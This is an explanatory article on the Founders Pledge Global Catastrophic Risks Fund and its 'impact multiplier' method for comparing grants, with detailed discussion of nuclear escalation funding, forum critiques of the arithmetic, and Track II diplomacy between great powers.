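# The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund: how it justifies its grants with "impact multipliers"

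## What the fund is and what its managers set out to do

The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) is a pooled charitable fund, open to any donor, that pays for work to prevent or limit disasters on a worldwide scale. Nuclear war between major powers is one such disaster; an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be others. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, opened the fund in October 2022. Its managers can seldom show that a grant averted a disaster, so they justify their choices largely by looking for "impact multipliers", features of the world that make one funding opportunity more effective than another by some factor. (The phrase has a second use at Founders Pledge, which calls itself an impact multiplier because it helped to move $31.10 to charities in 2025 for every dollar donated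 to it. That is a fundraising ratio and has nothing to do with the method.)

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Members promise to give away a share of what they make from their businesses, and pay no fee. Founders Pledge's *Our story* reports that, as of April 2025, more than 2,050 members had pledged over $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion. Just over $323 million, or roughly a fifth of the donations, had gone to organisations that Founders Pledge's researchers identified as high-impact in ten years, according to Yang's *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants*.

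Members who want help get personal advice from Founders Pledge and can open a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity, from which they decide which grants to recommend, one at a time. Under the rules in Founders Pledge's *Our Funds*, a pooled fund's managers, who usually come from the research team, choose its grants, and nobody can take a contribution back or transfer it to another account. The managers also find and evaluate projects that other donors pay for directly, which are called advised grants. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page lists advised grants separately, and some of them are larger than any grant the fund itself paid for in 2025.

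Letting the managers decide makes sense only for a donor who trusts their judgement. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income and recommends where to give it, used to recommend the GCR Fund because Founders Pledge ran it. It later limited its recommendations to charities and funds backed by evaluators that it had investigated and chosen to rely on. Its *Founders Pledge* entry now lists the fund, without recommending it, as a programme that donors can support through the platform.

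### The October 2022 announcement

Christian Ruhl, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, announced the fund on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the announcement Founders Pledge named five areas of work:

- war between great powers, such as a clash between the United States and China over Taiwan;
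- nuclear war, especially new threats to stability such as weaknesses in the systems that command and control the weapons;
- AI, from autonomous weapons to systems powerful enough to transform society;
- biological catastrophes, whether natural, accidental or deliberate;
- emerging threats from other new technologies.

The fund would also pay for field-building, and for new ways of studying the risks, including probabilistic forecasting and experimental wargames.

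The fund placed special emphasis on international stability throughout the list, for two reasons. Ruhl believed that relations between the great powers shape several of the biggest risks at once. He also called international security "a current specialty" of the team, though he expected its expertise to widen. A small team may well do better by funding what it knows, but its expertise alone would not make international security more important than the other areas.

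The managers promised active grantmaking, meaning they would help design projects or find people to run them instead of waiting for applications. They also wanted to seed new organisations, commit money for several years at a time and move quickly when a political opening appeared. For example, Founders Pledge recounts that in 2024 the fund's manager noticed that several organisations were running talks between American and Chinese experts without coordinating, so popular topics came up twice and others not at all. The fund and the US National Academies set up a twice-yearly forum, the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, to divide up the topics. An individual donor was unlikely to spot that gap from outside. Early on, the managers asked charities not to send unsolicited applications, but Founders Pledge now accepts funding requests as well.

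Ruhl pitched the fund to two kinds of donor. He told those who prioritize the far future that safeguarding humanity's long-term prospects was among the most important things anyone can work on. He told everyone else that some of this work passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, even counting only people alive today. His example was an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, which might reduce the danger from weapons already in development and also lay the groundwork for later diplomacy over much more powerful AI.

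### The vocabulary of the method

The fund uses the term "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Extinction is the most extreme case, but catastrophes far short of it also count.

Neglectedness is how little money or effort a problem already receives. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities. Founders Pledge argued in its 2023 guide for donors, *Global catastrophic biological risks*, that philanthropists must take up the subject "because no one else has". Yet in mid-2026 its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page put philanthropic spending on catastrophic biological risk at tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Neglect is a matter of degree, so the useful comparison is between spending and the size of the problem.

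Tractability is how much of a problem extra money or effort can solve. Even an enormous risk that others ignore can be a poor target for donations if nobody knows how to reduce it.

The first factor that the fund's managers list for evaluating grants is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the same project a month later, the grant only made the project start a month earlier, however good the project was.

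In Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, a fundraising page, the fund's team said it preferred "high-leverage hits-based interventions, often via policy advocacy". Hits-based giving means accepting that many grants will fail in the hope that a few will do enough good to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund makes ten grants of equal size, of which nine achieve nothing and one does a hundred times as much good as a safe grant would have done. Together they do ten times as much good as ten safe grants. This reasoning holds only if the successful grant really did that much good, and someone has to be able to tell whether it did.

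### Giving now or investing to give later

When Founders Pledge opened the GCR Fund, it already had a fund for large-scale risks, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which dates from 2021. That fund invests its donations until its managers find an unusually good time to spend them, which may take decades or, according to a history on the EA Forum, centuries or millennia. The GCR Fund instead makes grants on a rolling basis. In December 2022, Tom Barnes, another researcher at Founders Pledge, explained how a donor might choose between the two.

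The choice between the two funds depends largely on when the danger comes. Someone who thinks the worst threats are near, and that people can reduce them today, has reason to prefer the GCR Fund, while someone who expects high investment returns, or a future crisis that will need hundreds of millions of dollars at once, has reason to prefer the patient fund. Barnes also raised the idea of a "time of perils", a period in which humanity has the technology to destroy itself but not yet the means to protect itself. If such a period is under way and will soon end, money is worth most now, but if there will be many, it makes sense to hold some back.

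One of his invented donors, Carol, gives even odds to two views. The first is that only existing people count morally and that reducing catastrophic risks is the best way to save them. The second is that the long-term future is overwhelmingly important and that most threats to it lie in later centuries. She does not expect to settle the question, so she puts half her money in each fund.

Barnes anticipated the objection that a donor who believes the GCR Fund is even 2% better in expectation should give it everything, because splitting the money lowers the expected good. He answered that nobody's estimate is reliable enough to support that conclusion. This doesn't fully justify splitting, because a donor with no idea which fund is better loses nothing in expectation by picking one. A preference for splitting therefore needs another reason, such as a wish to avoid being entirely wrong.

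His practical argument is better. Because the GCR Fund works actively with people in the field, its managers would know whom to pay if a dangerous pandemic broke out, and they could tell the managers of the larger reserve. A reader replied that this addressed their long-standing worry that patient funds would neglect to build the capacity to spend well when the time came.

### Barnes's doubts about the public case

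Carol's first view contains the implicit premise that a donor who cares only about people now alive does best by reducing catastrophic risks. A year later Barnes thought this was probably false. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023), a personal post of 27 November that he labelled "pretty uncertain", he objected mildly to a shift he had noticed among effective altruist organisations, which were talking about global catastrophic risks instead of "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

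Barnes objected partly because the new label hides distinctions that longtermists care about. They think a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is far less bad than one that kills everybody, if the survivors recover. Preventing catastrophe also doesn't determine how good the future will be. Barnes pointed out that if avoiding extinction moves humanity from 0% to 1% of its potential, getting from 1% to 100% would add 99 times as much value.

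He also guessed, without calculating it, that if one ignores the far future, relieving the suffering of farmed animals would do more good than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. He worried that it would be dishonest for organisations that act for longtermist reasons to recruit supporters by giving other reasons and not disclosing their own.

Several replies disputed this. A commenter named Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, said that the broader label describes a real coalition and isn't just public relations. Barnes asked whether an impartial donor who isn't a longtermist would do more good by giving to AI or other catastrophic risks than to animals or global health, and she said yes. Ian David Moss reported that rough calculations at his organisation, the Effective Institutions Project, supported the same conclusion even when they counted only the next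 ten years, though they left out animals. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can said that the organisation had renamed its own cause area to include donors with different values. Nobody in the exchange laid out a full calculation, so it left most of the disagreement unresolved.

Barnes was not writing about the GCR Fund. His complaint about honesty hardly applies to the fund, since Ruhl had stated both motives openly, but his point about cost-effectiveness does. Some catastrophic-risk grants may pass a cost-benefit test because their benefits exceed their costs, but a donor who cares only about the present needs to know that the grants also do more good than spending on bed nets or animal welfare, which is a harder standard to meet. The fund also pools donations, so contributors cannot choose to pay only for grants with near-term aims or only for those with long-term ones, though Ruhl had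 said that some grants would serve mainly one and some mainly the other.

### Publications and staff

Most of the fund's reasoning is in six pieces of research posted on the EA Forum within eighteen months of each other. The dates for all but the AI guide come from Ruhl's author page, *christian.r*.

- **24 January 2023:** *Call me, maybe?*, on hotlines, the emergency communication links between rival governments.
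- **14 February 2023:** *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, on work that acts after the first use of a nuclear weapon. Work "left of boom" acts before it.
- **25 July 2023:** *Nuclear Risk and Philanthropic Strategy*, the nuclear guide for donors.
- **31 October 2023:** *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, the biological guide.
- **21 June 2024:** the AI guide, by Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
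- **9 July 2024:** *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, on how unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states might influence their governments.

Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 and later became its lead on global catastrophic risks and manager of the fund. It is unclear when he left these roles. Open Philanthropy's staff page, *Christian Ruhl*, gives June 2025 as the date he joined that foundation and describes his work at Founders Pledge as previous. The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its *Christian Ruhl* page gives the same date. But Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) calls him co-lead of the fund "for 2025 & part of 2026". He may have kept a role in the fund after changing employers, but neither organisation explains the overlap. June 2025 is the more reliable date for his change of job because it comes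 from his new employer.

Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, succeeded him. Founders Pledge introduced her as the new lead in a notice listed under 27 January 2026 on its *Latest news* page. Her staff profile, *Libbie Prescott*, still describes her as overseeing the fund, but by mid-2026 the programme's page listed Matt Lerner, the head of research, as program lead, with Sammy Martin and Eli Sepulveda as the rest of the team.

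Barnes is not on that page either. He joined in September 2021 and went on secondment to the UK government in 2024 as an AI policy expert, according to Founders Pledge's *Tom Barnes* profile, which has no leaving date. So neither of the two people who wrote most of the published reasoning is on the current team list, although the programme keeps their central thesis that cooperation between the great powers comes first.

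### The trouble with counting deaths averted

Some of Founders Pledge's other grants are fairly easy to judge. For example, it supports an Indian programme that gives very poor women productive assets and training. Researchers can find the women and measure their incomes, and Yang cites studies in which participants gained about $5 in benefits for each dollar spent.

Nothing like this is possible for a war that did not happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% a year and a grant cuts it by a hundredth, to 0.99%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe rises from about 90.4% to 90.5%. If one catastrophe would kill a billion people, the grant prevents about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. That is an excellent result, but someone looking back on the decade would almost certainly see the same outcome with or without the grant.

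Delay makes this worse. In 2023 the fund's managers advised donors to back "Averting Armageddon", a three-year project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on keeping a limited nuclear war from growing into a total one. The real test of its ideas would come only if somebody used a nuclear weapon, perhaps decades after the money ran out. It is also hard to tell whether a project caused a policy change. Officials who change a policy after attending unofficial talks have usually also read intelligence reports, listened to allies and argued with colleagues, and they may not know what persuaded them.

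Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* quotes Erik Byrenius, a member of the organisation, who compares his giving to venture investing, with a few successes making up for the rest. Venture investors eventually find out which companies succeeded, but the managers of the GCR Fund mostly won't find out which grants did. They still have to choose between grants, and they can do so by asking which of two is likely to do more good, and by what factor, without knowing how much good either one does.

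## Finding the features that make one grant worth many times another

The fund's way of comparing grants comes from Founders Pledge's climate team, which faced a similar difficulty. A charity that lobbies for better energy research policy may influence a law, the law may make a technology cheaper, and other countries may then adopt it, all over several decades. Nobody can run a trial of this. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) admitted in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* that they couldn't say whether a given project would avert a ton of carbon dioxide for a tenth of a cent or for $10, a 10,000-fold difference.

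They argued that a donor needs to know only whether the project is likely to beat the alternatives, such as planting trees. In the same way, people can be confident that a motorcycle is more dangerous than a car without knowing how likely they are to die using either. They used impact multipliers to make such comparisons.

In a May 2023 update, Founders Pledge described software that its climate team was building to compare many grants at once. It also mentioned that the team's work on multipliers had helped its work on global catastrophic risks, including Ruhl's forthcoming nuclear guide. Ruhl acknowledged this help when Founders Pledge published the guide, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, that July.

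He was looking for what he called critical multipliers, the few features that most sharply separate good options from bad ones. In global health, the critical multiplier is helping the world's poorest people. The climate team roughly estimates that moving money from a rich country's poor to the global poor multiplies its effect by about 100, while choosing the best charity for the global poor adds a factor of about 10, so most of the gain comes before anyone has studied a particular charity.

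### The multiplication rule

Suppose that the good a grant does per dollar is the product of several factors, such as the size of the problem, the share of it that a dollar removes and the chance that nobody else would have paid. Then, for two grants A and B:

(value per dollar of A ÷ value per dollar of B) = (A ÷ B on factor 1) × (A ÷ B on factor 2) × … × (A ÷ B on factor n)

If grant A is ten times as good as grant B on one factor, three times as good on another and half as good on a third, a dollar given to A does 15 times as much good. Factors the grants share cancel out. If both rely on policy advocacy, for example, the comparison is the same whether advocacy is worth 5 or 20 times as much as direct work. The ratio can therefore be much more certain than the estimate of either grant's impact.

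When the factors are uncertain, multiplying their averages gives the right expected value only if they are independent. The 2021 guide has a toy example in which they aren't. It assumes a 50% chance that mainstream low-carbon technologies fail, and a 50% chance that the world is heading for 6 degrees of warming instead of 3. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. But the failure of clean technology is a main reason the world might get very hot, so Ackva and colleagues put that chance at 40%.

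This can change which grant looks best. Suppose help is worth eight times as much in the 6-degree world. A backup technology that is useful only if the mainstream ones fail is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.3 units, and a project that is useful only if they succeed is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 units. The backup is nearly three times as valuable, but someone who assumed independence would value both at 2.25 units.

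### The climate team's worked example

*How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to two invented charities. Organization A campaigns for carbon removal in Europe, and Organization B supports advanced geothermal energy in the United States. The paper scores both on seven factors, giving each factor a range of possible values and simulating many draws from those ranges.

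The charities were equal on advocacy and promoting innovation, and similar on region and organisational strength. B did better on technology because, in over 90% of simulations, geothermal energy was more cost-effective than capturing carbon dioxide from the air. B was also a better hedge against the failure of other solutions, and slightly more likely to need the money. B's average score was 123 and A's was 3.7. The paper calls this "about a 40x difference", though the ratio is closer to 33. B scored higher in 91% of simulations.

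Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) also posted the paper on the EA Forum, where a commenter named Vasco found two mathematical problems. The first was in the claim that the absolute value of a typical climate grant is uncertain by a factor of at least 3,000, a number reached by multiplying uncertainties of 3, 10, 10 and 10. Vasco pointed out that independent errors partly offset each other, because a grant is unlikely to be unlucky at every step. If the factors are lognormal, a standard assumption, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 63. Johannes Ackva, the first author, agreed that 3,000 was wrong, but said that a realistic case would have seven or more uncertainties, and the estimate would still be too vague to judge a grant against a fixed bar. The paper therefore overstated how uncertain absolute estimates are, though they are still poor.

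The second problem was how to average. Vasco said that a donor should divide the average value of one grant by the average value of the other, instead of averaging the ratio across simulations. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Grant A does 10 units of good and grant B does 1 in the first, and the reverse is true in the second. The grants are equally good, since both do 5.5 units on average. But the average of A ÷ B is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05, and so is the average of B ÷ A, which makes each grant look about five times as good as the other.

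Ackva replied that the team does generally care about the expected ratio, which was the quantity Vasco had warned against. He said the 91% figure was meant to show that confident comparisons are possible despite large uncertainty. Vasco restated the objection, and the thread has no further answer. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison of 123 with 3.7, which is a ratio of averages. The 91% figure is weaker evidence, because a grant that does less good than another 91% of the time can still be the better choice if it does far more good in the other 9%. A fund that makes hits-based grants should expect such cases.

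### What Ruhl kept

Ruhl kept the multipliers, but his nuclear papers have no simulations and no probability distributions for them. He distrusted complicated models of nuclear war because there is almost nothing to test them against, and preferred to reason from a few simple facts about the problem. Ackva described the versions of the framework that had influenced the nuclear and biological work as "less formalized". According to Founders Pledge's *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026), the climate team still aimed to release the software to organisations working in other cause areas.

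Leaving out the simulations is defensible, since their results would be guesses if their inputs were. But a single round number doesn't show how much it depends on its assumptions. The nuclear guide also counts a focus on the great powers and on policy advocacy as multipliers, but the size of a war and the neglect of work that limits it are the easiest to check by hand.

### The size of the war

For the sake of argument, Ruhl supposed that an all-out nuclear war would kill 1 billion people and an act of nuclear terrorism would kill 100,000. All else equal, preventing the war would be 10,000 times as effective as preventing the terrorism. He added in a footnote that all else is obviously not equal.

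The comparison has at least two more factors: the chance of each event and the share of that chance that a dollar removes. If the terrorist attack is 100 times as likely as the war, the ratio falls from 10,000 to 100. If the war is also 100 times harder to prevent, the ratio falls to 1, and the donor has no reason to prefer either.

Differences of 100-fold are plausible here. Ruhl cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is around 1% a year, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%, which are themselves 100-fold apart. The death toll is a good reason to look at the largest wars first, but making the choice also requires estimates of the other two factors.

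Ruhl also argued that damage grows faster than the size of a war. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people, so at the same rate 100 such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million. But Xia and colleagues estimated, in a 2022 paper he cites, that a war on that scale between India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ruhl concluded that, to the nearest order of magnitude, 100 bombs would kill 1,000 times as many people as one.

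Nearly all of the excess comes from the famine. The direct deaths are about 190 to 390 times those at Hiroshima. The famine estimate depends on models of nuclear winter, the cooling that the soot would cause, and scientists dispute these models. For this same 100-bomb war, published estimates range from slight cooling, mostly near the poles, to almost 2°C worldwide. Many of the high death tolls assume that farmers wouldn't adapt, and nobody knows how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Ruhl set all of this out and called the science "shoddy". He answered that even if the famine estimate is twice too high, more than 100 million people might starve. That is true, but some models predict so little cooling that the estimate may need to be cut by much more than half.

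Vasco raised a different problem in the comments on the guide. In Xia and colleagues' results, the number of people without food rises almost in proportion to the amount of soot, which suggests that damage grows roughly in line with the size of the war. The thread has no reply to this. Both views could be right if a single bomb makes too little smoke to change the climate and the damage is roughly proportional once there is enough smoke to do so.

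Ruhl himself expected the curve to flatten for the very largest wars, and said that donors need only the coarse point that big wars are disproportionately worse than very limited ones. If damage were proportional to the number of bombs, stopping one war of 1,000 bombs would be worth the same as stopping ten wars of 100. For donors who care most about the far future, stopping the larger war might still be worth more, since a larger war is more likely to cause a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

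### How little money goes to the right of boom

Most of the harm in a nuclear war would come well after the first explosion. Ruhl suspected that few donors paid for "right of boom" work, which aims to keep such a war small, end it or feed the survivors. To check, he searched all the grants listed under "Nuclear Issues" in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants. He counted those whose descriptions suggested they might be right of boom, including unclear cases. He also looked for grants in Open Philanthropy's database and on other funders' websites, and added the money given to ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after a nuclear war. Right-of-boom work received at most a thirtieth of the field's funding. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ruhl he would be surprised if it was that much.

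Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* lists 19 grants worth about $16.7 million. Roughly three quarters of the money went to ALLFED, Rutgers University's research on the effects of nuclear war, and Penn State's research on emergency food. Only one grant marked "yes", $400,000 to George Washington University, was explicitly for research on controlling escalation. Ruhl thought escalation control might be one of the best things a donor could fund, and funding for it was far scarcer than the one-thirtieth figure suggests.

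Ruhl warned that the figure has gaps, since he may have mislabelled some grants and missed others, and the index leaves out government work. Parts of US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, study what to do if deterrence fails, but he could not measure how much of this work they do. He and Acton thought that official interest would give outside research more influence, but government analysts may already have taken some of the easy opportunities.

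Ruhl treated the funding gap as a possible multiplier of 30 or more. A 30-to-1 gap in spending makes the next dollar 30 times as valuable only under two strong assumptions. The first is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of spending, the multiplier is only about 5.5. The second assumption is that both kinds of work can do equal good. If doubling the right-of-boom budget did a thirtieth as much good as doubling the rest, the multiplier would disappear.

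There is some reason to start by treating preventing the first use of a nuclear weapon and preventing escalation as equally valuable. The expected deaths from an escalating nuclear war are the chance of first use, times the chance that it escalates, times the death toll. A 10% cut in either chance therefore prevents the same number of expected deaths, and nobody knows which cut is cheaper.

### Whether the neglect is deserved

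Neglect is a reason to give only if other donors stay away for bad reasons. Ruhl suggested eight explanations for the neglect. Some donors think nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves and don't rank wars by size. The work is ideologically awkward for both left and right, looks bad for a foundation that wants to stand for peace, and can be highly technical. Researchers may have no interest in it, and funders and think tanks may take their lead from governments, where most offices concentrate on prevention. Only the last two explanations imply that the money would do less good: donors may believe that the work can't succeed, or that it is dangerous because leaders might be readier to start a war that looks survivable or winnable.

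Ruhl's answer about the danger was that wars can start by accident regardless of what people study, and that civil defence might make an attacker less sure of what its weapons would achieve. Vasco replied that uncertainty generally makes war more likely, citing the political economist Chris Blattman. Ruhl called the concern valid and said more research on escalation would help answer it.

This doubt is serious for the method because multipliers scale up harm as much as benefit, so they are useful only when there are good grounds to think that a grant helps at all. Ruhl pointed out that more popular goals face the same doubt. Abolishing nuclear weapons, for instance, might lead states to build biological weapons instead, which could be worse.

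A commenter named David objected more generally that neglect doesn't show that work is cost-effective. He recommended explicit models and linked to three. Ruhl thanked him and said he planned to cite them in the larger guide. The guide's main argument still rests on simple heuristics, so the 30-to-1 figure lacks an estimate of what the neglected work could achieve.

Another commenter, Stephen, worried that philanthropists may be unable to influence escalation, because leaders struggle to control a war once it starts and decisions pass to fewer people. Ruhl agreed that this was "probably the biggest issue", but expected to find easy opportunities because so few people had looked. He suggested studying how to contain a nuclear war with North Korea, how enemies could communicate during one, and how escalation would work among three nuclear powers. His expectation is reasonable for research,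 since a first serious study may be cheap and informative, but there is much less reason to expect that leaders at war would act on the findings.

### Robust diversification

Ruhl used robust diversification, a principle from the 2021 climate guide, to turn these considerations into a strategy. The principle is to spread money over approaches that fail under different conditions, and to favour those that still work in the worst cases. The climate team applied it by supporting both new clean technology and efforts to stop the building of long-lived polluting infrastructure. New technology does less good if old power plants keep running for decades, which is also when preventing their construction matters most.

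Most of the money in nuclear philanthropy goes to prevention, while right-of-boom work helps if prevention fails. Spreading money across both doesn't by itself raise the expected good, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that help is worth most in the worst cases. It also depends on what other donors do. Because they already concentrate on prevention, one donor can diversify the field by funding only the neglected right-of-boom work.

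### Money that would arrive after a war began

Vasco's main objection was that Ruhl had counted only past spending. If there is a 0.1% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in a given year, and governments and others would respond by spending $1 trillion on limiting the damage, the expected spending is $1 billion a year. That is nearly twice what Ruhl had found for left-of-boom work (prevention) over the whole decade from 2012 to 2022, so prevention is the neglected side by this count.

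Ruhl overlooked the comment at first and later answered it under the nuclear guide. Many nuclear wars would escalate faster than anyone could make a grant, and a war might wipe out foundations' investments or the financial system they rely on. Governments and ordinary donors would quickly step in after a war, so a farsighted donor adds more before one, when less than $10 million can shape the whole field. Some technologies, such as emergency foods, need years of development, and policies meant to keep a war limited must go through slow official processes.

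Vasco accepted that money spent before a war is probably more effective, but asked how much more. If it is 30 times as effective, the expected $1 billion is equivalent to about $33 million a year now. Philanthropists were spending roughly that much on prevention, so the two sides would be about equally neglected.

Ackva thought 30 was far too low. He guessed the figure was probably in the thousands, and infinite for some projects, because nobody can set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow once they are fighting a nuclear war. If the factor is 1,000, the $1 billion shrinks to $1 million a year and Ruhl's conclusion stands. Ackva added that if preparation were only 30 times as effective, society would have little reason to prepare for unlikely catastrophes at all. Vasco disagreed, because both sides of nuclear work could still be badly neglected compared with what governments usually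 fund.

Nobody in the exchange calculated the factor, and it must differ from project to project. Some relief work can wait until a war starts, but hotlines and plans for limiting escalation have to be in place beforehand. The reply is therefore a stronger defense of escalation control than of right-of-boom work as a whole.

### Long chains of guesses

In Ruhl's September 2023 *AMA* ("ask me anything") thread on the EA Forum, a questioner who worked on similar problems observed that research on catastrophic risks prevents deaths only if it attracts attention or money, persuades policymakers, changes what they do and thereby reduces the risk. Each step can fail, and any estimate of the overall effect depends largely on what the evaluator already believed.

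Ruhl agreed that this was difficult and noted that riskier projects in global health have the same problem. He thought the most promising way forward was to keep refining the multipliers, as his climate colleagues were doing. In another answer, he said evaluators should probably judge catastrophic-risk work by relative impact.

Comparing two grants removes some of the guesswork, but only for the links they share. Two projects that both try to persuade the Pentagon share most of their chain, but a Pentagon project and an emergency-food project share much less, so the choice between them again depends on the evaluator's prior beliefs. A ratio between two catastrophic-risk grants also doesn't show whether either does more good than buying bed nets.

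## Choosing the intervention: why relations between the great powers come first

Before the fund's managers can use multipliers to rank kinds of work, they have to decide which kinds to compare. They start with relations between the great powers, mainly the United States, China and Russia. They argue that the largest wars need the largest arsenals, that rivalry between the countries with those arsenals also worsens biological and AI risks, and that a few governments control most of the resources for reducing all these risks. If a small donation can change what those governments do, it can do far more good than paying for the work directly.

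### Why three countries matter so much

In the nuclear guide, Founders Pledge gives two reasons for a great-power multiplier. A war between the United States and Russia, or in future between the United States and China, would be far worse than one involving only a minor nuclear power such as Israel. Great powers also lead or coerce weaker states, so a change in American policy is likely to affect NATO and other allies. Ruhl did not quantify the benefit and left open whether anyone could. Because the category is fuzzy, he suggested a "simplistic binary multiplier", which a grant either has or lacks.

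One could object that the first reason repeats the multiplier for the size of the war. A donor who credits a grant once because large wars kill more people, and again because great powers fight large wars, has counted the same fact twice. A yes-or-no test also leaves out India and Pakistan, although the famine estimate Ruhl relies on is for a war between them.

Relations between the great powers affect other risks through the "security dilemma". A state that feels insecure arms itself, its rival takes this as a sign of hostility and arms too, and both end up less safe although neither planned to attack. Ruhl gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. When the United States renounced such weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked on the programme and later defected, wrote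 that they had no doubt offensive work continued at Fort Detrick, an American laboratory doing defensive research. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Ruhl suggests that more contact between experts could "perhaps" have prevented this. He sees a similar problem in AI, where a method that makes a system safer can also make it more useful, so a rival may mistake a safety programme for an attempt to get ahead.

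### Fifty government dollars for each donated dollar

Governments make all the decisions about nuclear weapons and keep much of the relevant information secret. They also spend many billions of dollars on the weapons, so a donor who influences a small part of that spending can redirect more money than any foundation has. Founders Pledge illustrates this with Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

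Two foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, paid for a report on controlling the Soviet arsenal as the country broke up. Ash Carter, a Harvard professor who later became US secretary of defense, wrote it. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering legislation, and Ruhl thinks the report and Carter's advice probably sped it up. The 1991 Nunn-Lugar Act provided $500 million. By 2005 the government had spent over $5 billion on the resulting programme, which helped to eliminate more than 7,500 warheads.

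Ruhl estimates that the foundations spent $5 million to $10 million. He takes the higher figure and gives them 10% of the credit:

- 10% of $5 billion is $500 million, or 50 times the $10 million they spent.
- 10% of 7,500 warheads is 750, or 75 for each million dollars donated.

The 10% is a subjective guess, and the multiplier is proportional to it. If the foundations deserve 1% of the credit, the multiplier is 5. If that 1% applies only to the original $500 million, on the grounds that Congress would have renewed a working programme anyway, the multiplier is 0.5, meaning the grants moved less money than they cost.

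One could also object that this is a famous success. If only one such campaign in 50 does as well and the rest change nothing, advocacy moves an average of one government dollar per donated dollar. The number of warheads destroyed is an imperfect measure too, since Ruhl warns donors not to confuse disarmament with reducing the expected damage from war. The case shows that a report delivered at the right moment can influence a very large budget, but a multiplier of 50 is much too high for a typical grant.

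### How unofficial talks are supposed to lower risk

Unofficial talks are the fund's main way of trying to influence two rival governments at once. Track II dialogues involve only experts and former officials, while serving officials also join Track 1.5 dialogues. Ruhl thinks the line between them is blurry, since Chinese participants attend only with official permission. He complained that supporters of such talks often speak of "building trust" without explaining how trust between a few experts changes what a state does. In Founders Pledge's account, information can get from the meeting to a government in five steps:

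1. A well-connected organizer brings together people whom each government listens to.
2. They learn about the other side's views and plans, partly from what people say and partly from who attends and who defers to whom. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the official sessions and speak more freely over drinks.
3. They brief their own governments, as both sides expect. Some participants may be there to collect intelligence, which can help if the aim is to reassure the other side.
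4. Analysts check the claims against other evidence, such as satellite images and reports from other dialogues.
5. Officials revise their view of the rival's intentions or abilities, and may then decide against a weapon or policy that they had thought they needed.

Participants in talks can also do work that diplomats have no time for, which Ruhl calls a "diplomatic subsidy". They can solve a technical problem before formal negotiations start, or try out a proposal that would embarrass a government if the other side rejected it publicly. They can keep a discussion going after a president who doesn't want it is elected, and some later take government jobs.

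The mechanism Ruhl finds strongest is drawing officials' attention to a danger they have overlooked. He describes Track II as "multi-pronged advocacy" because the same meeting can influence several governments, including China's, where foreign donors can hardly pay for ordinary lobbying. Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet contacts with Western scientists, found that centralized power sometimes helped, because a general secretary who was won over to an idea could overcome resistance from the military and its industries. Ruhl had expected an authoritarian state to be hard to influence this way, and he calls it a major uncertainty how far Evangelista's finding applies to China.

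### The evidence that talks work

The best historical case is Pugwash, a series of conferences where Soviet and Western scientists met during the Cold War. Negotiations over a nuclear test ban had stalled because the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell secret tests from earthquakes, and the Soviets objected. Pugwash participants proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited the group with a breakthrough. Governments never used the detectors, but the proposal helped the negotiations that produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

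In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani Martin examined the group's part in a later agreement. Martin wanted to learn how much good a dialogue can do at its best, which matters if a few successes account for most of the benefit. That is a reasonable aim, but a dialogue chosen because it preceded a treaty may reveal little about dialogues in general. A donor also needs to know how often such successes happen, and Martin agreed that this requires studying more typical cases.

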